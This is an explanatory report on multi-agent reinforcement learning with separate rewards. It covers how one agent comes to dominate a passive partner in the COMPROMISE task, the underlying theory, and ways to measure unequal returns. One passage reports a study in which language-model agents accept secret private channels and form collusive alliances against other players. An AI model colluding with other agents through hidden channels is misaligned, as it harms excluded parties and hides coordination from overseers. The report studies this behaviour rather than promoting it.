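# Exploitation and domination in competitive multi-agent learning when rewards are not shared

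## Two agents that learn side by side with separate rewards

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs (agents) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the action served its goal. In some tasks every agent receives the same reward, while in others the rewards are unshared, meaning each agent is rewarded only for its own goal. Unshared rewards can lead to one agent not pursuing its goal and the other learning to exploit that.

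The clearest documented case is in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2019). They trained pairs of agents on COMPROMISE, a task in which a spring links two agents and each has its own landmark to reach. In some runs, one agent made no effort to reach its landmark, and the other dragged it from one goal to the next and collected most of the reward. Roy and colleagues called this domination. It often appeared with TeamReg, their method of training agents to predict each other and to be predictable, but not with the baseline methods. The passive agent either never learned to pursue its own goal or learned to yield.

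### Markov games, returns and best responses

The usual mathematical model for two agents in one environment is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Shapley introduced it in 1953, and *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) brought it into reinforcement learning. Until then, researchers had mostly used the Markov decision process, which has a single learner, so any second agent could only be part of the environment, with fixed behaviour.

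A Markov game for two agents has a set of states $S$, each of which describes everything relevant about the environment at one moment. Each agent $i$ has a set of actions $A_i$ and receives a private observation $o_i$ of the state. In COMPROMISE, an agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the other agent and the landmarks. A transition function $P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ once both agents have acted. Each agent also has its own reward function, $R_1$ or $R_2$, which may depend on the state and both actions.

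An agent's policy, $\pi_i$, is its rule for choosing actions: it maps an observation to an action, or to a probability for each action. The agent's return is the total reward it collects over an episode, that is, one run of the task from start to finish. Learning algorithms usually maximise the expected discounted return, which gives later rewards less weight:

$$J_i(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \, r_{i,t}\right]$$

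Here $r_{i,t}$ is the reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Roy and colleagues used episodes of 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, so a reward of 10 that is 20 steps ahead counts for about 3.6 now.

How well agent 1 does, $J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, depends on both agents' policies, so in general agent 1 has no single best policy, only a best policy against a particular partner. This policy, called the best response, is the $\pi_1$ that maximises $J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ while $\pi_2$ stays fixed. With $\pi_2$ fixed, the game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem.

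An early experiment by Littman shows how much a policy's success can depend on its opponent. He trained policies to play a simple football game on a four-by-five grid. Two of them used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and, in this experiment, ignored the opponent's move. Both won more than 99% of their completed games against an opponent that moved at random. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger against it. The Q-learning policies won no games against their challengers, while two policies from an algorithm that prepares for the worst possible opponent won 35.0% and 37.5%. Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. The players' strictly opposed interests made the damage as large as it can be, but a learning partner can also adapt to a fixed policy when interests are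 less opposed.

### Why each agent's environment keeps changing

When both agents learn at once, neither has a fixed partner to respond to. For agent 1, the chance of reaching a next state after its own action averages over whatever agent 2 might do:

$$P_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2)\, P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

The physics of the task, $P$, stays the same throughout training. But each time agent 2 updates $\pi_2$, the left-hand side changes, and the same action in the same state starts to have different consequences. This is called non-stationarity. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates it with Rock-Paper-Scissors. If agent A always plays Rock, agent B's best response is Paper, and as soon as A's policy shifts, B's best response shifts too.

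An agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays fixed, because the other agent has updated its policy. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that the convergence guarantees of single-agent learning no longer hold in this setting. Stored experience also becomes outdated, since it records how an earlier version of the other agent behaved. Littman warned in 1994 that two Q-learners could "lock up", meaning that both stop improving too early, although his own pair did well against random and hand-built opponents.

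*Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (Sunehag, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2023) observes that when agents have separate reward functions, researchers commonly run a single-agent algorithm for each one. Each agent then in effect treats the other as part of the environment. Such an agent is a naive learner, which adapts to what its partner does now but does not model the partner as learning too.

### Shared, zero-sum and mixed-motive rewards

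*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three relations between the two reward functions, though the names for them vary between authors. With a shared reward, $R_1 = R_2$, and the agents form a team. With a zero-sum reward, $R_1 = -R_2$, and whatever one agent gains the other loses. In a mixed-motive task, the agents have individual rewards that partly align and partly conflict.

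Whether agents share a reward or earn separate ones can change their behaviour even when the environment is identical. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe a foraging task in which two agents collect resources and pay a small penalty for every step. If they share one reward, the best plan is to divide the resources between them and finish quickly. If each agent earns reward only for what it collects itself, it may do better to take everything, starting with the resources nearest to the other agent, even though the episode then lasts longer. A shorter episode would still reduce the penalty for both agents, but this shared interest no longer determines how they act.

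A shared reward would remove the incentive to exploit a partner, because no agent could raise its own return without raising the other's by the same amount. But it would also create a credit assignment problem. If one agent does something useful while the other does something unhelpful, both receive the same reward, which does not distinguish their contributions. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, as Du and colleagues note, but the resulting games contain many stable outcomes that are worse than what the agents could have reached together.

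In the strict sense, "competitive" means that the agents' rewards sum to a constant, such as zero. In much of the literature on multi-agent learning, it means only that the rewards are separate. Roy and colleagues call COMPROMISE their only task with a competitive component because it is the only one in which the agents do not share their rewards. An agent in this task earns 10 when it reaches its own landmark and loses nothing when the other agent reaches the other landmark. By the definitions above, COMPROMISE is a mixed-motive task, not a contest.

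The agents come into conflict through the physics. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that even when an agent's reward depends only on the state and its own actions, the other agent still influences the next state. In COMPROMISE, each agent exerts this influence through the spring.

### Actor, critic and MADDPG

Roy and colleagues based their experiments on an actor-critic algorithm, which splits learning between two components, usually neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return the agent can expect from taking a given action in a given situation. The critic learns by comparing its estimate with the reward received plus its own estimate for the next step. The actor then shifts its actions toward those with higher estimated returns.

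The single-agent algorithm DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) applies this to continuous actions, such as a force of any size in any direction. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, extended it to several agents under the name MADDPG. Each agent has its own actor, which sees only that agent's observation, and its own critic, which during training sees the observations and actions of both. After training the critics drop out, and each agent acts on its own observation alone. For agent 1, with a policy $\mu_1$ that has adjustable parameters $\theta_1$, the direction of the update is

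$$\nabla_{\theta_1} J_1 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_1}\mu_1(o_1)\;\nabla_{a_1} Q_1(o_1, o_2, a_1, a_2)\big|_{a_1=\mu_1(o_1)}\Big]$$

The second factor is the slope of the critic $Q_1$, which is how much agent 1's expected return would change if the agent altered its action slightly. The first factor translates that change of action into a change of parameters.

Lowe and colleagues gave every agent a separate critic so that the method would work with any combination of rewards, including conflicting ones. The critic $Q_1$ estimates only agent 1's return. It takes agent 2's action as an input because that action helps predict agent 1's return, but agent 2's return appears nowhere in the formula. The formula also has no term for what agent 2 will learn next, since the gradient is taken only through $a_1$. A MADDPG agent therefore has better information in training than a naive learner, but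 it has the same objective of maximizing its own return.

The extra information eases non-stationarity, because once the critic has both actions as inputs, the transition probabilities no longer depend on either policy. But the value the critic must estimate still changes as the partner learns, since future rewards depend on the partner's later actions.

How much the centralised critic helps seems to depend on the task. In a communication task from Lowe and colleagues, a "speaker" must direct a "listener" to the right landmark, and the reward depends on the distance to the landmark, so the agents get feedback at every step. The listener reached the landmark 84.0% of the time with MADDPG and 32.0% with DDPG. Roy and colleagues rewarded their agents only for success, and there MADDPG almost never beat DDPG by a significant margin. On a task in which two linked agents must bounce a ball towards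 a target, the mean returns were 4.0 and 3.6, with standard errors of about 1.5. The two papers used different tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, but Roy and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a critic can reinforce a good joint action only after the agents have found it by chance.

MADDPG is no longer widely used. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), newer methods such as MAPPO often perform better, though centralised critics have become common.

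### Sparse rewards

A reward is sparse if the agent receives it only on reaching the goal. The reward in COMPROMISE is sparse because an agent gets 10 at its landmark and zero everywhere else, even one step away.

The formula above shows why this is hard for a beginner. If an agent has never reached its landmark, every transition in its memory has a reward of zero, so its critic learns that all actions are worth about zero. The critic's slope is then close to zero, and so is the update to the actor. The agent may be acting badly at every step, but its experience contains no evidence that any other action would be better.

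Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, found that such an agent drifts from where it started even before it finds any reward. They studied a very easy task, in which an agent on a line earns its reward as soon as it takes any step to the left, however small. They made one action in ten random so that the agent would keep finding the reward by accident. About 1% of the 10,000 training runs still failed after 100,000 steps, and in every failed run the actor had settled on moving right as fast as possible. In a version with no reward, the noise of training alone quickly pushed the actor to one extreme or the other.

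Training always succeeded when the agent found the reward within the first 50 steps, but the success rate fell to 87% when it had found none in the first 1,600. By then the actor could be in a region where the critic's output was flat, and later rewards did not get it out. Stuck runs did not recover even when Matheron and colleagues replaced the agent's exploration with perfect behaviour after 20,000 steps, which filled its memory with successes.

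Their analysis covers a single agent in a deterministic environment. The proof does not extend to two agents, because a partner's movements change what an agent experiences. But MADDPG updates its actors the same way DDPG does, and it has the same weakness. An agent that misses its goal early may end up with a policy that hardly moves, and by then its partner may already be learning to respond to it.

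### What a regulariser adds

Researchers have tried to fill this gap with additional training signals. A regulariser is an extra term in the objective that favours some property of the policy other than its return:

$$J_i^{\text{total}} = J_i + \lambda\, \Omega_i$$

The term $\Omega_i$ measures the property, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much it counts relative to the return. For example, when Lowe and colleagues trained one agent to model another's policy, they added an entropy term with a weight of 0.001 to the model's accuracy. The entropy term favours models that keep some probability on every action.

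The experimenter chooses the regulariser separately from the task's reward and usually leaves it out of the reported return, so an agent can do well on the total objective and still receive little reward. The regulariser's influence also varies over training, because the update follows the sum of two gradients, $\nabla J_i + \lambda \nabla \Omega_i$. If the agent is already collecting reward, the first gradient is large and the second changes the update's direction only slightly. The first gradient is close to zero if the agent has never reached its goal, so the regulariser then largely determines how the policy changes.

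A small $\lambda$ does not necessarily prevent this. Roy and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which scales each step by the recent size of the slope, so a weak signal with no competition can move the policy about as fast as a strong one. They wanted their regularisers to have this influence so that they could guide agents towards coordination before any reward has arrived. The influence is just as strong when the term favours behaviour that leads an agent away from its own goal.

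## Why separate rewards make a passive partner worth dragging

Whether an agent gains from a partner that has strayed from its own goal depends on the task. In COMPROMISE it gains a great deal, even though neither agent loses reward when the other scores. The spring ties the agents' movements together, so while they are travelling to one landmark, they usually cannot travel to the other.

### How COMPROMISE works

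Roy and colleagues built the task in a modified version of OpenAI's multi-agent particle environment, a simulator in which agents are small circles that push themselves around a flat arena. The spring between the two agents pulls them towards each other only when they stretch it beyond its resting length.

The agents and their landmarks start every episode at random positions. When an agent reaches its own landmark, it receives 10 points and that landmark moves to a new random position, while the other stays where it is. Each episode lasts 100 steps, so an agent's return depends on how many times it reaches its landmark in that time. The reward includes no penalty for effort. Both agents can observe both landmarks, so lack of information doesn't explain why an agent would neglect its partner's landmark.

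An agent can move somewhat freely near its partner, but the two have to make longer trips together. If they push equally hard in opposite directions, the spring stretches until its pull cancels their pushes, and neither gets any further. If only one pushes, it can tow the other.

According to Roy and colleagues, under a good joint policy the agents reach their landmarks one after the other, for instance by always heading together for the closer one. When they reach it, the agent that owns it scores and the landmark moves to a new position. Neither agent loses out in the long run, because each landmark is the closer one about half the time.

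This policy is efficient because the closer of two random landmarks is, on average, nearer than a single random landmark. If a landmark were equally likely to be any distance from 0 to 40 steps away, the average distance would be 20 steps to one landmark but about 13 to the closer of two. The policy probably saves fewer steps in the actual task, since the pair tends to leave the more distant landmark for later.

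### The best response to a passive partner

If agent 2 is passive and exerts no force of its own, agent 1 can move the pair anywhere. Only agent 1's own landmark adds to its return, so it does best by reaching that landmark as often as possible in 100 steps.

The fastest way to do this is to go straight to the landmark every time. Each trip runs from the landmark's old position to its new one. The new position is random and does not depend on the agent's route, so a detour past the partner's landmark adds steps without making later trips shorter. The agent's speed on arrival and the position of the partner trailing behind it could make a small difference. Discounting makes a detour even less worthwhile. At a discount factor of 0.95, a delay of 14 steps cuts the present value of the agent's next reward by about half.

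A detour would also bring agent 1 nothing in return, because a passive partner follows the spring whether or not it scores. This differs from tasks where an agent can benefit from helping its partner because the partner will then help it, or would otherwise stop helping. Agent 1's best response to a passive partner is therefore to always head for its own landmark. Roy and colleagues describe domination as optimal for the stronger agent as long as the other remains "docile".

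### A worked example

This example uses invented trip times: an average of 20 steps to an agent's own landmark and 14 to the closer of the two landmarks. It also assumes that the pair moves equally fast whether one agent tows the other or both push in the same direction.

If agent 1 drags its partner, it completes five trips in 100 steps and earns 50, while agent 2 earns nothing. The example ignores the rewards a real partner would sometimes earn by passing over its own landmark by chance. If the pair serves both landmarks, it completes seven trips and earns 70 in total. One agent scores four times and the other three, so each averages 35 over many episodes. In the table's third case, both agents always pull towards their own landmarks, get in each other's way and earn 20 each, a figure that is also invented.

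| Behaviour | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 drags a passive partner | 50 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| The pair serves both landmarks | 35 | 35 | 70 | 35 |
| Both agents pull their own way | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

With separate rewards, agent 1 gets 50 by dragging its partner and only 35 by serving both landmarks. If the experimenter instead gave each agent the sum of both rewards, agent 1 would still get 50 by dragging but would get 70 by serving both landmarks.

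This result does not depend much on the particular numbers. Let $a$ be the average length of a trip to an agent's own landmark and $b$ the average length of a trip to the closer one. Ignoring unfinished trips, dragging earns agent 1 a return of $1000/a$, and serving both landmarks earns each agent $500/b$. An agent that maximizes only its own return therefore prefers dragging if $a < 2b$. This holds in practice because an agent scores on every second trip on average when the pair serves both landmarks, and two trips with a stop on the way take longer than one direct trip. But the total return is higher when the pair serves both landmarks, as long as choosing the closer landmark saves any time ($b < a$).

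Economists would call the partner's lost points an externality, a harm that one party's choice imposes on another. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment with the same kind of incentive, on a task called Commons Harvest. Agents earn 1 point for each apple they pick. Apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain in a patch, and a bare patch never recovers. The agent that picks an apple keeps the whole reward, but the slower regrowth leaves fewer apples for all the agents.

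Willis and colleagues trained agents with separate rewards and gradually increased their number from one to seven. In all five training runs, groups of two to four agents kept the patches productive. With five or more, the agents stripped the patches bare and all ended up worse off. Willis and colleagues' explanation is that each agent bears a smaller share of the damage in a larger group, although coordination also becomes harder as the group grows. When an agent drags a passive partner in COMPROMISE, only the partner misses out on points.

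### How much weight on the partner's return is enough

Between fully separate and fully summed rewards lie objectives that count the partner's return in part. Suppose that agent 1 maximises $J_1 + wJ_2$, where the weight $w$ is 0 for separate rewards and 1 for summed rewards. In the worked example, serving both landmarks is better for agent 1 when

$$35 + 35w > 50 + 0w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w > \frac{15}{35} \approx 0.43$$

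The numerator is what agent 1 gains by dragging, and the denominator is what its partner loses. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, derive a threshold of the same form for simple two-player games, but they apply it to the logarithms of the payoffs. Logarithms make it much worse to leave a partner with almost nothing. If the dragged agent in the example earned 1 instead of 0, the threshold on their formula would be only about 0.10. (With exactly 0 the formula does not apply, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.)

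Willis and colleagues express the same idea as an exchange of rewards. Each of two agents keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and receives a share $1-s$ of its partner's. They define a task's self-interest level as the largest share that agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. For two agents, this level ranges from 1, when selfish agents would cooperate anyway, down to one half, when only a fully shared reward is enough. A weight of 0.43 corresponds to keeping 70%. Agent 1 then receives 35 whether it drags its partner (70% of 50) or the pair serves both landmarks (70% of its own 35 plus 30% of its partner's 35).

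The size of the reward doesn't affect this threshold. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), which defines the self-interest level for simple games, notes that the level stays the same if all the payoffs are multiplied by a positive number, so dragging would be just as tempting whether a landmark was worth 1 point or 1,000. The threshold does depend on trip times. Without rounding to whole trips, the threshold for $w$ is $2b/a - 1$, which is 0.4 in the example. It would be 0.1 if a trip to the closer landmark took 11 steps and 0.9 if it took 19. The less time the pair saves by going to the closer landmark, the more agent 1 has to value its partner's return before it stops dragging.

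An agent with a weight $w$ between 0.43 and about 0.67 would not drag a passive partner, but would still resist a partner that tried to drag it. Suppose agent 2 always pulls towards its own landmark. Agent 1 can give way, which leaves it with 0 and its partner with 50, or pull back, which leaves both with 20. Giving way is better for agent 1 only if $50w > 20 + 20w$, that is, if $w$ is above about 0.67. Willis and colleagues require an agent to prefer cooperation whatever its partner does. By that stricter standard, the agents in this example could keep only 60% of their own rewards.

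### Why domination is not an equilibrium

Dragging is agent 1's best response to a passive partner, but agent 2 can do better if it stops being passive. In the worked example, agent 2 earns 0 while agent 1 drags it and 20 if it starts to pull towards its own landmark. Domination is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, which requires that neither agent can raise its return by changing only its own policy.

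The example has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma if each agent chooses between taking turns and always pulling its own way, and an agent that tries to take turns with a selfish partner gets nothing. An agent gets 50 points for exploiting its partner, 35 when both cooperate, 20 when both pull their own way, and 0 when it alone cooperates. Xu and colleagues explain that the only equilibrium of such a game is for both players to defect, although both would be better off cooperating. So if both agents followed their own interests in this simplified game, they would end up in a tug-of-war with 20 points each, rather than one agent collecting everything.

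This conclusion depends on the invented figure of 20. If two agents pulling against each other cancelled out completely and both earned 0, agent 2 would gain nothing by pulling all the time. The payoffs would then resemble the game of Chicken, in which it can be rational to give way to an opponent who will not.

But agent 2 in COMPROMISE can also let agent 1 tow it around and push only when it comes close to its own landmark. A short push sideways could then earn it 10 points, and there is no penalty for effort. As long as such chances sometimes arise, occasional pushing earns more than complete passivity, even if a constant tug-of-war would earn nothing.

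An arrangement that is not an equilibrium can still last for a long time in training. Even if agent 2 would gain by pulling, it can fail to learn this for thousands of episodes because the reward is sparse. Meanwhile, agent 1 earns more by dragging than it would by taking turns, so its own reward gives it no incentive to change.

The mean return can hide domination. When agent 1 drags its partner, the mean is 25, which is below the 35 of a pair that serves both landmarks but above the 20 of a pair in a tug-of-war. Someone who saw only the means would rank domination above a tug-of-war, in which both agents pursue their goals. If agent 2 learned to pull, its return would rise from 0 to 20 while the mean fell from 25 to 20, so the weaker agent's progress would look like a setback for the pair. Roy and colleagues saw a similar drop in the mean when dominated agents began to pull towards their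 own landmarks.

### What the rewards leave unexplained

With separate rewards, an agent gains by exploiting a passive partner, but this does not explain why the partner becomes passive, since both agents have the same incentive to reach their own landmarks. If separate rewards were enough to produce domination, it should have been common with every algorithm that Roy and colleagues trained on COMPROMISE, but it was very rare with the baselines.

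Passive agents also appear when rewards are shared. Willis and colleagues note that the credit assignment problem can produce "lazy" agents when they train with a team reward. Such an agent may do little and still receive the full reward. A passive agent in COMPROMISE receives almost nothing, so its passivity must come from something that outweighs its reward or keeps it from learning what earns the reward. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attributes this passivity to TeamReg's predictability term, the part of the training objective that rewards an agent for acting as its partner predicts. An agent trained to behave predictably became "subservient" to its partner and neglected its own goal.

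## Measuring how unequal the returns are

In their main results, Roy and colleagues reported only the mean return over agents, which can hide domination. The mean for TeamReg on COMPROMISE was 8.8, which could come from two agents with 8.8 each or from one with 17.6 and another with zero. They saw the domination only when they looked at the two agents separately.

### The return gap

The simplest comparison is to subtract one agent's return from the other's. This works within one training run but can fail when averaged over several, because COMPROMISE gives both agents the same task and either can become dominant. If agent 1 wins 50 to 0 in five runs and agent 2 wins 50 to 0 in another five, the average difference is zero. Averaging each agent's learning curve over the ten runs has the same flaw, since both agents would average 25.

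The solution is to drop the sign before averaging over runs. The return gap of a single run is

$$G = |\bar{R}_1 - \bar{R}_2|$$

where $\bar{R}_i$ is agent $i$'s average return over a set of evaluation episodes. In the example, every run has a gap of 50, and so the average is 50 too. It also helps to show each run as a separate point, because an average gap of 25 could mean that half the runs ended in total domination or that all of them were moderately unequal. Roy and colleagues plotted the difference for each of 150 runs per algorithm, which let them trace the large gaps to runs with a high $\lambda_2$, the weight on being predictable.

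Because the gap is never negative, chance alone tends to make it positive. Suppose two agents serve both landmarks and score seven times per episode, so that one gets 40 points and the other 30. If each is equally likely to get the 40, the expected gap is about 2.5 with 10 evaluation episodes and 0.8 with 100. A small gap therefore means little without a comparison, such as a baseline algorithm's gap over the same number of episodes.

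Researchers should also plot the gap over the whole of training, since domination can end. In Roy and colleagues' runs it tended to appear early and weaken once the losing agent began to pull, so measuring the gap only for the final policies could miss it. The plot takes little extra work, because they already evaluated their agents about 300 times in each final run, which is enough for a detailed curve.

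*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) shows that total returns can be similar at the start and end of training even when the agents' behaviour is very different. The agents gathered apples under much the same rules as in Commons Harvest, and each could fire a beam that removed another from the game for 25 steps. The total return began high, fell by more than half after about 900 episodes, and later recovered to slightly above its original level. By then the agents were constantly removing one another, which left fewer of them picking apples at any time.

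### The equality measure

A return gap of 10 is total domination if the agents earn 10 and 0, but hardly matters if they earn 110 and 100. Perolat and colleagues used a measure that takes the size of the returns into account. For $N$ agents with returns $R_1, \dots, R_N$, equality is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|}{N\,(R_1 + \dots + R_N)}$$

The numerator adds up the return gaps of all pairs of agents, counting each pair once. The whole fraction is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Two agents form only one pair, so for them the formula reduces to

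$$E = 1 - \frac{|R_1 - R_2|}{2(R_1 + R_2)}$$

Returns of 35 and 35 give an equality of $E = 1$. Returns of 50 and 0, where one agent dominates totally, give $E = 1 - 50/100 = 0.5$, the lowest possible score for two agents with non-negative returns. A score of 0.6 means that one agent collects 90% of the reward, although it may look moderately equal. For two agents, using $2E - 1$ makes the scale run from 0 to 1. For $N$ agents with non-negative returns, the lowest possible value of $E$ is $1/N$.

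The measure does not work when returns can be negative. For example, returns of 30 and −20 give an equality of −1.5. This cannot happen in COMPROMISE, which has no penalties, but it can in tasks that penalize agents for each step or collision.

Equality is also undefined when every agent earns zero, which is common early in training with sparse rewards. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) avoids the division by zero by adding a small constant to the average in the denominator. A group that earns nothing then has a Gini coefficient of 0 and an equality of 1, the highest possible. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) compares ways to share out a common pool, and the Gini coefficient there was lowest after welfare had collapsed, because nobody got anything. Two agents in a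 tug-of-war at 20 points each would also have an equality of 1. Equality is therefore informative only alongside the mean or total return.

The measure also works for agents that do not learn during the experiment. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, applied it to groups of four language-model agents playing either Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, or Cleanup, in which players collect apples but must also keep a river clean so that apples keep growing. Partway through, the researchers offered one agent a secret tool, either a private channel for messages or a set of strategic hints. The tool became active if the agent accepted it and a partner of its choice agreed to join.

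| Final equality | No tool | Secret channel | Secret hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.595 | 0.694 |
| Cleanup | 0.937 | 0.670 | 0.786 |

With four players, equality would be 0.25 if one player took everything and 0.5 if two players split everything evenly. The 0.595 for the secret channel in Liar's Bar is not far from what it would be if the pair took everything. But scores in that game were already quite unequal without any tool, so the drop in Cleanup is the larger effect. Zeng and Rudzicz computed equality from cumulative scores, which include the games before the tools became active, so equality in the later games alone was probably lower than these figures. The gameplay results come from four small models and three random seeds.

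### Equal totals without turn-taking

If agent 1 dominates agent 2 for 50 episodes and agent 2 then does the same to agent 1 for another 50, the return gap over all 100 episodes is zero and equality is 1. Both measures would have the same values if the agents had taken turns throughout.

Researchers have studied turn-taking in Battle of the Exes, a game that Hawkins and Goldstone devised for human players in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments* (2016). Two people who have just separated each choose between two coffee shops, one better than the other. Both get something if they choose different shops, but neither gets anything if they meet. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) uses payoffs of 3 for the player at the better shop and 2 for the other.

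One-sided control is stable in this game because a player who always gets 2 would get 0 by contesting the better shop. In COMPROMISE, by contrast, a dragged agent can gain by pulling. *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) trained pairs of Q-learning agents on the shop game and distinguished three outcomes for an agent: dominating, being dominated, and taking turns.

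Hawkins and Goldstone measured fairness by counting how often each player got the higher payoff and dividing the smaller count by the larger. They measured stability separately, as how well earlier rounds predict later ones. Among pairs in their experiment who could change direction while moving, average fairness was 0.69 whether the better target paid 2 cents or 4 (the other always paid 1). But behaviour was much more stable when the better target paid 4 cents.

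Papadopoulos and colleagues designed six metrics specifically to measure alternation. The metrics compare play with perfect alternation, in which each of $n$ agents wins exactly once in every $n$ consecutive episodes. Each metric gives every window of $n$ consecutive episodes a weight between 0 and 1, then averages the weights. Within a window, $f$ is the number of different agents that reach the prize, $\tau$ is the total number of arrivals, $w$ is the number of episodes with a sole winner, $g$ is the number of agents with exactly one sole win, and $Y_\ell$ is the number of agents that arrive in episode $\ell$.

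| Metric | Weight of a window | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| FALT | $f/\tau$ | Repeated arrivals by the same agents |
| qFALT | $(f/\tau)^2$ | The same, more steeply |
| EALT | $wf/n^2$ | Ties and a lack of variety among the agents that arrive |
| qEALT | $(wf/n^2)^2$ | The same, more steeply |
| AALT | $g/\tau$ | Any agent without exactly one sole win |
| CALT | $(f/\tau)^2 \cdot \dfrac{\sum_\ell (n - Y_\ell)}{n(n-1)}$ | Repeated arrivals, with an extra penalty for ties |

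CALT is their main metric and AALT the strictest. Applying both to four invented sequences of eight episodes, in which agent A or agent B takes the whole reward each time, shows what equality leaves out:

| Winners | Equality | CALT | AALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B A B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A A B B A A B B | 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| A A A A B B B B | 1 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| A A A A A A A A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

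Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the metrics on a related task, the Honey-Jar Game, which they say is not equivalent to Battle of the Exes even with two players. In each episode, agents repeatedly choose whether to step towards a single prize or wait. An agent that arrives alone gets 100 and the others get nothing. If several but not all arrive together, each of them gets a small share, and if all arrive together, none gets anything. The researchers trained groups of two to ten Q-learning agents and compared them with agents that acted at random.

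The trained agents alternated less than the random ones. With two agents that could remember who had won the previous episode, CALT was 0.322 after training and 0.486 for random play. With five agents, it was 0.062 after training and 0.243 for random play. Yet in the five-agent case the ratio of the lowest to the highest total reward was 0.962, which would normally be considered almost perfectly fair. Random play by two agents reached 0.972 on a similar ratio of wins, so a high ratio is not evidence that agents have learned to share.

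These ratios can mislead partly because Papadopoulos and colleagues calculated them only over agents that had won or earned something. An agent that never wins is left out, so a pair in which one agent wins everything would score a perfect 1. On Hawkins and Goldstone's original definition, the same pair would score 0. Anyone who reports a fairness ratio should state how it treats agents that win or earn nothing.

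The experiment is stronger evidence about the measures than about learning algorithms. Papadopoulos and colleagues used one set of training parameters and one family of games, and they describe the result as a documented failure case. Low CALT can also result from ties as well as from long spells of control by one agent.

The metrics must be applied carefully in COMPROMISE. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest treating the agent with the highest reward in an episode as its winner, but one could also record which agent scores at each landmark. A cooperative pair that always heads for the closer landmark would not alternate strictly, because the landmarks appear at random. If each agent were equally likely to score next, CALT would be about 0.63 and AALT 0.5, and these values are a better standard for this task than 1.

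### Telling a passive agent from a less able one

These measures all describe how the reward is divided, but they don't explain why one agent gets so little. That agent may be passive, or it may be trying to reach its landmark with a weaker policy than its partner's. The forces it exerts are preliminary evidence of which explanation is right. A weaker agent pushes towards its own landmark and loses, whereas a passive one either hardly pushes or goes along with its partner.

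Behaviour during play can still be ambiguous. In Cleanup, Zeng and Rudzicz found that players outside the secret alliance almost stopped both cleaning the river and attacking others once the tools were active. These players might have become passive, or the alliance may have kept them from acting by attacking them, since an attack freezes a player for five steps. Changing the conditions can distinguish between such explanations.

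**Testing each agent alone.** An agent that reaches its landmark without a partner has the necessary skill, so if it earns almost nothing in the pair, it has either learned to yield or is being overpowered. An agent that fails alone probably never learned its goal. As a partial precedent, Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent in the apple game and found that it learned to harvest without exhausting the supply, so the task was learnable. But they trained that agent alone from the start, whereas the test suggested here uses an agent that has already learned in a pair. Because the agent's observations normally include its partner's position, it is safer to leave a motionless partner in the arena and detach the spring than to remove the partner.

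The experimenter can freeze both policies and pair each agent with partners from other runs. If the losing agent starts to score with a partner that pulls less, it can still pursue its goal. If the dominant agent's return collapses with a partner that pulls against it, its success depended on its original partner's passivity. Littman used the same general method in a published football experiment, testing frozen policies against several kinds of opponent to find out how easily an opponent could exploit them. Using partner swaps to diagnose passivity is this report's suggestion.

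**Swapping roles.** The two policies exchange bodies and landmarks, and the experimenter rearranges their observations so that each still finds its own landmark in the usual place. If the high return moves with the policy, the imbalance comes from what the agents learned, and if it stays with the body, the task favours one side. This test is also a suggestion, and in COMPROMISE it mainly checks that the simulator is symmetrical, as it should be. It would matter more in a task with unequal roles. In one of Perolat and colleagues' experiments, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam, and that agent took over a territory and collected more apples than the rest. Its advantage came at least partly from its role, so the other eleven were not necessarily passive or less able.

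## How an agent can train its partner to yield

In COMPROMISE, domination is unstable because a dragged agent could earn more by pulling. In some other tasks, an agent whose partner refuses to yield can do no better than give way, so its own reward keeps it passive and domination can last. Each agent in these tasks gains if it can make the other learn to yield.

### Yielding as a best response

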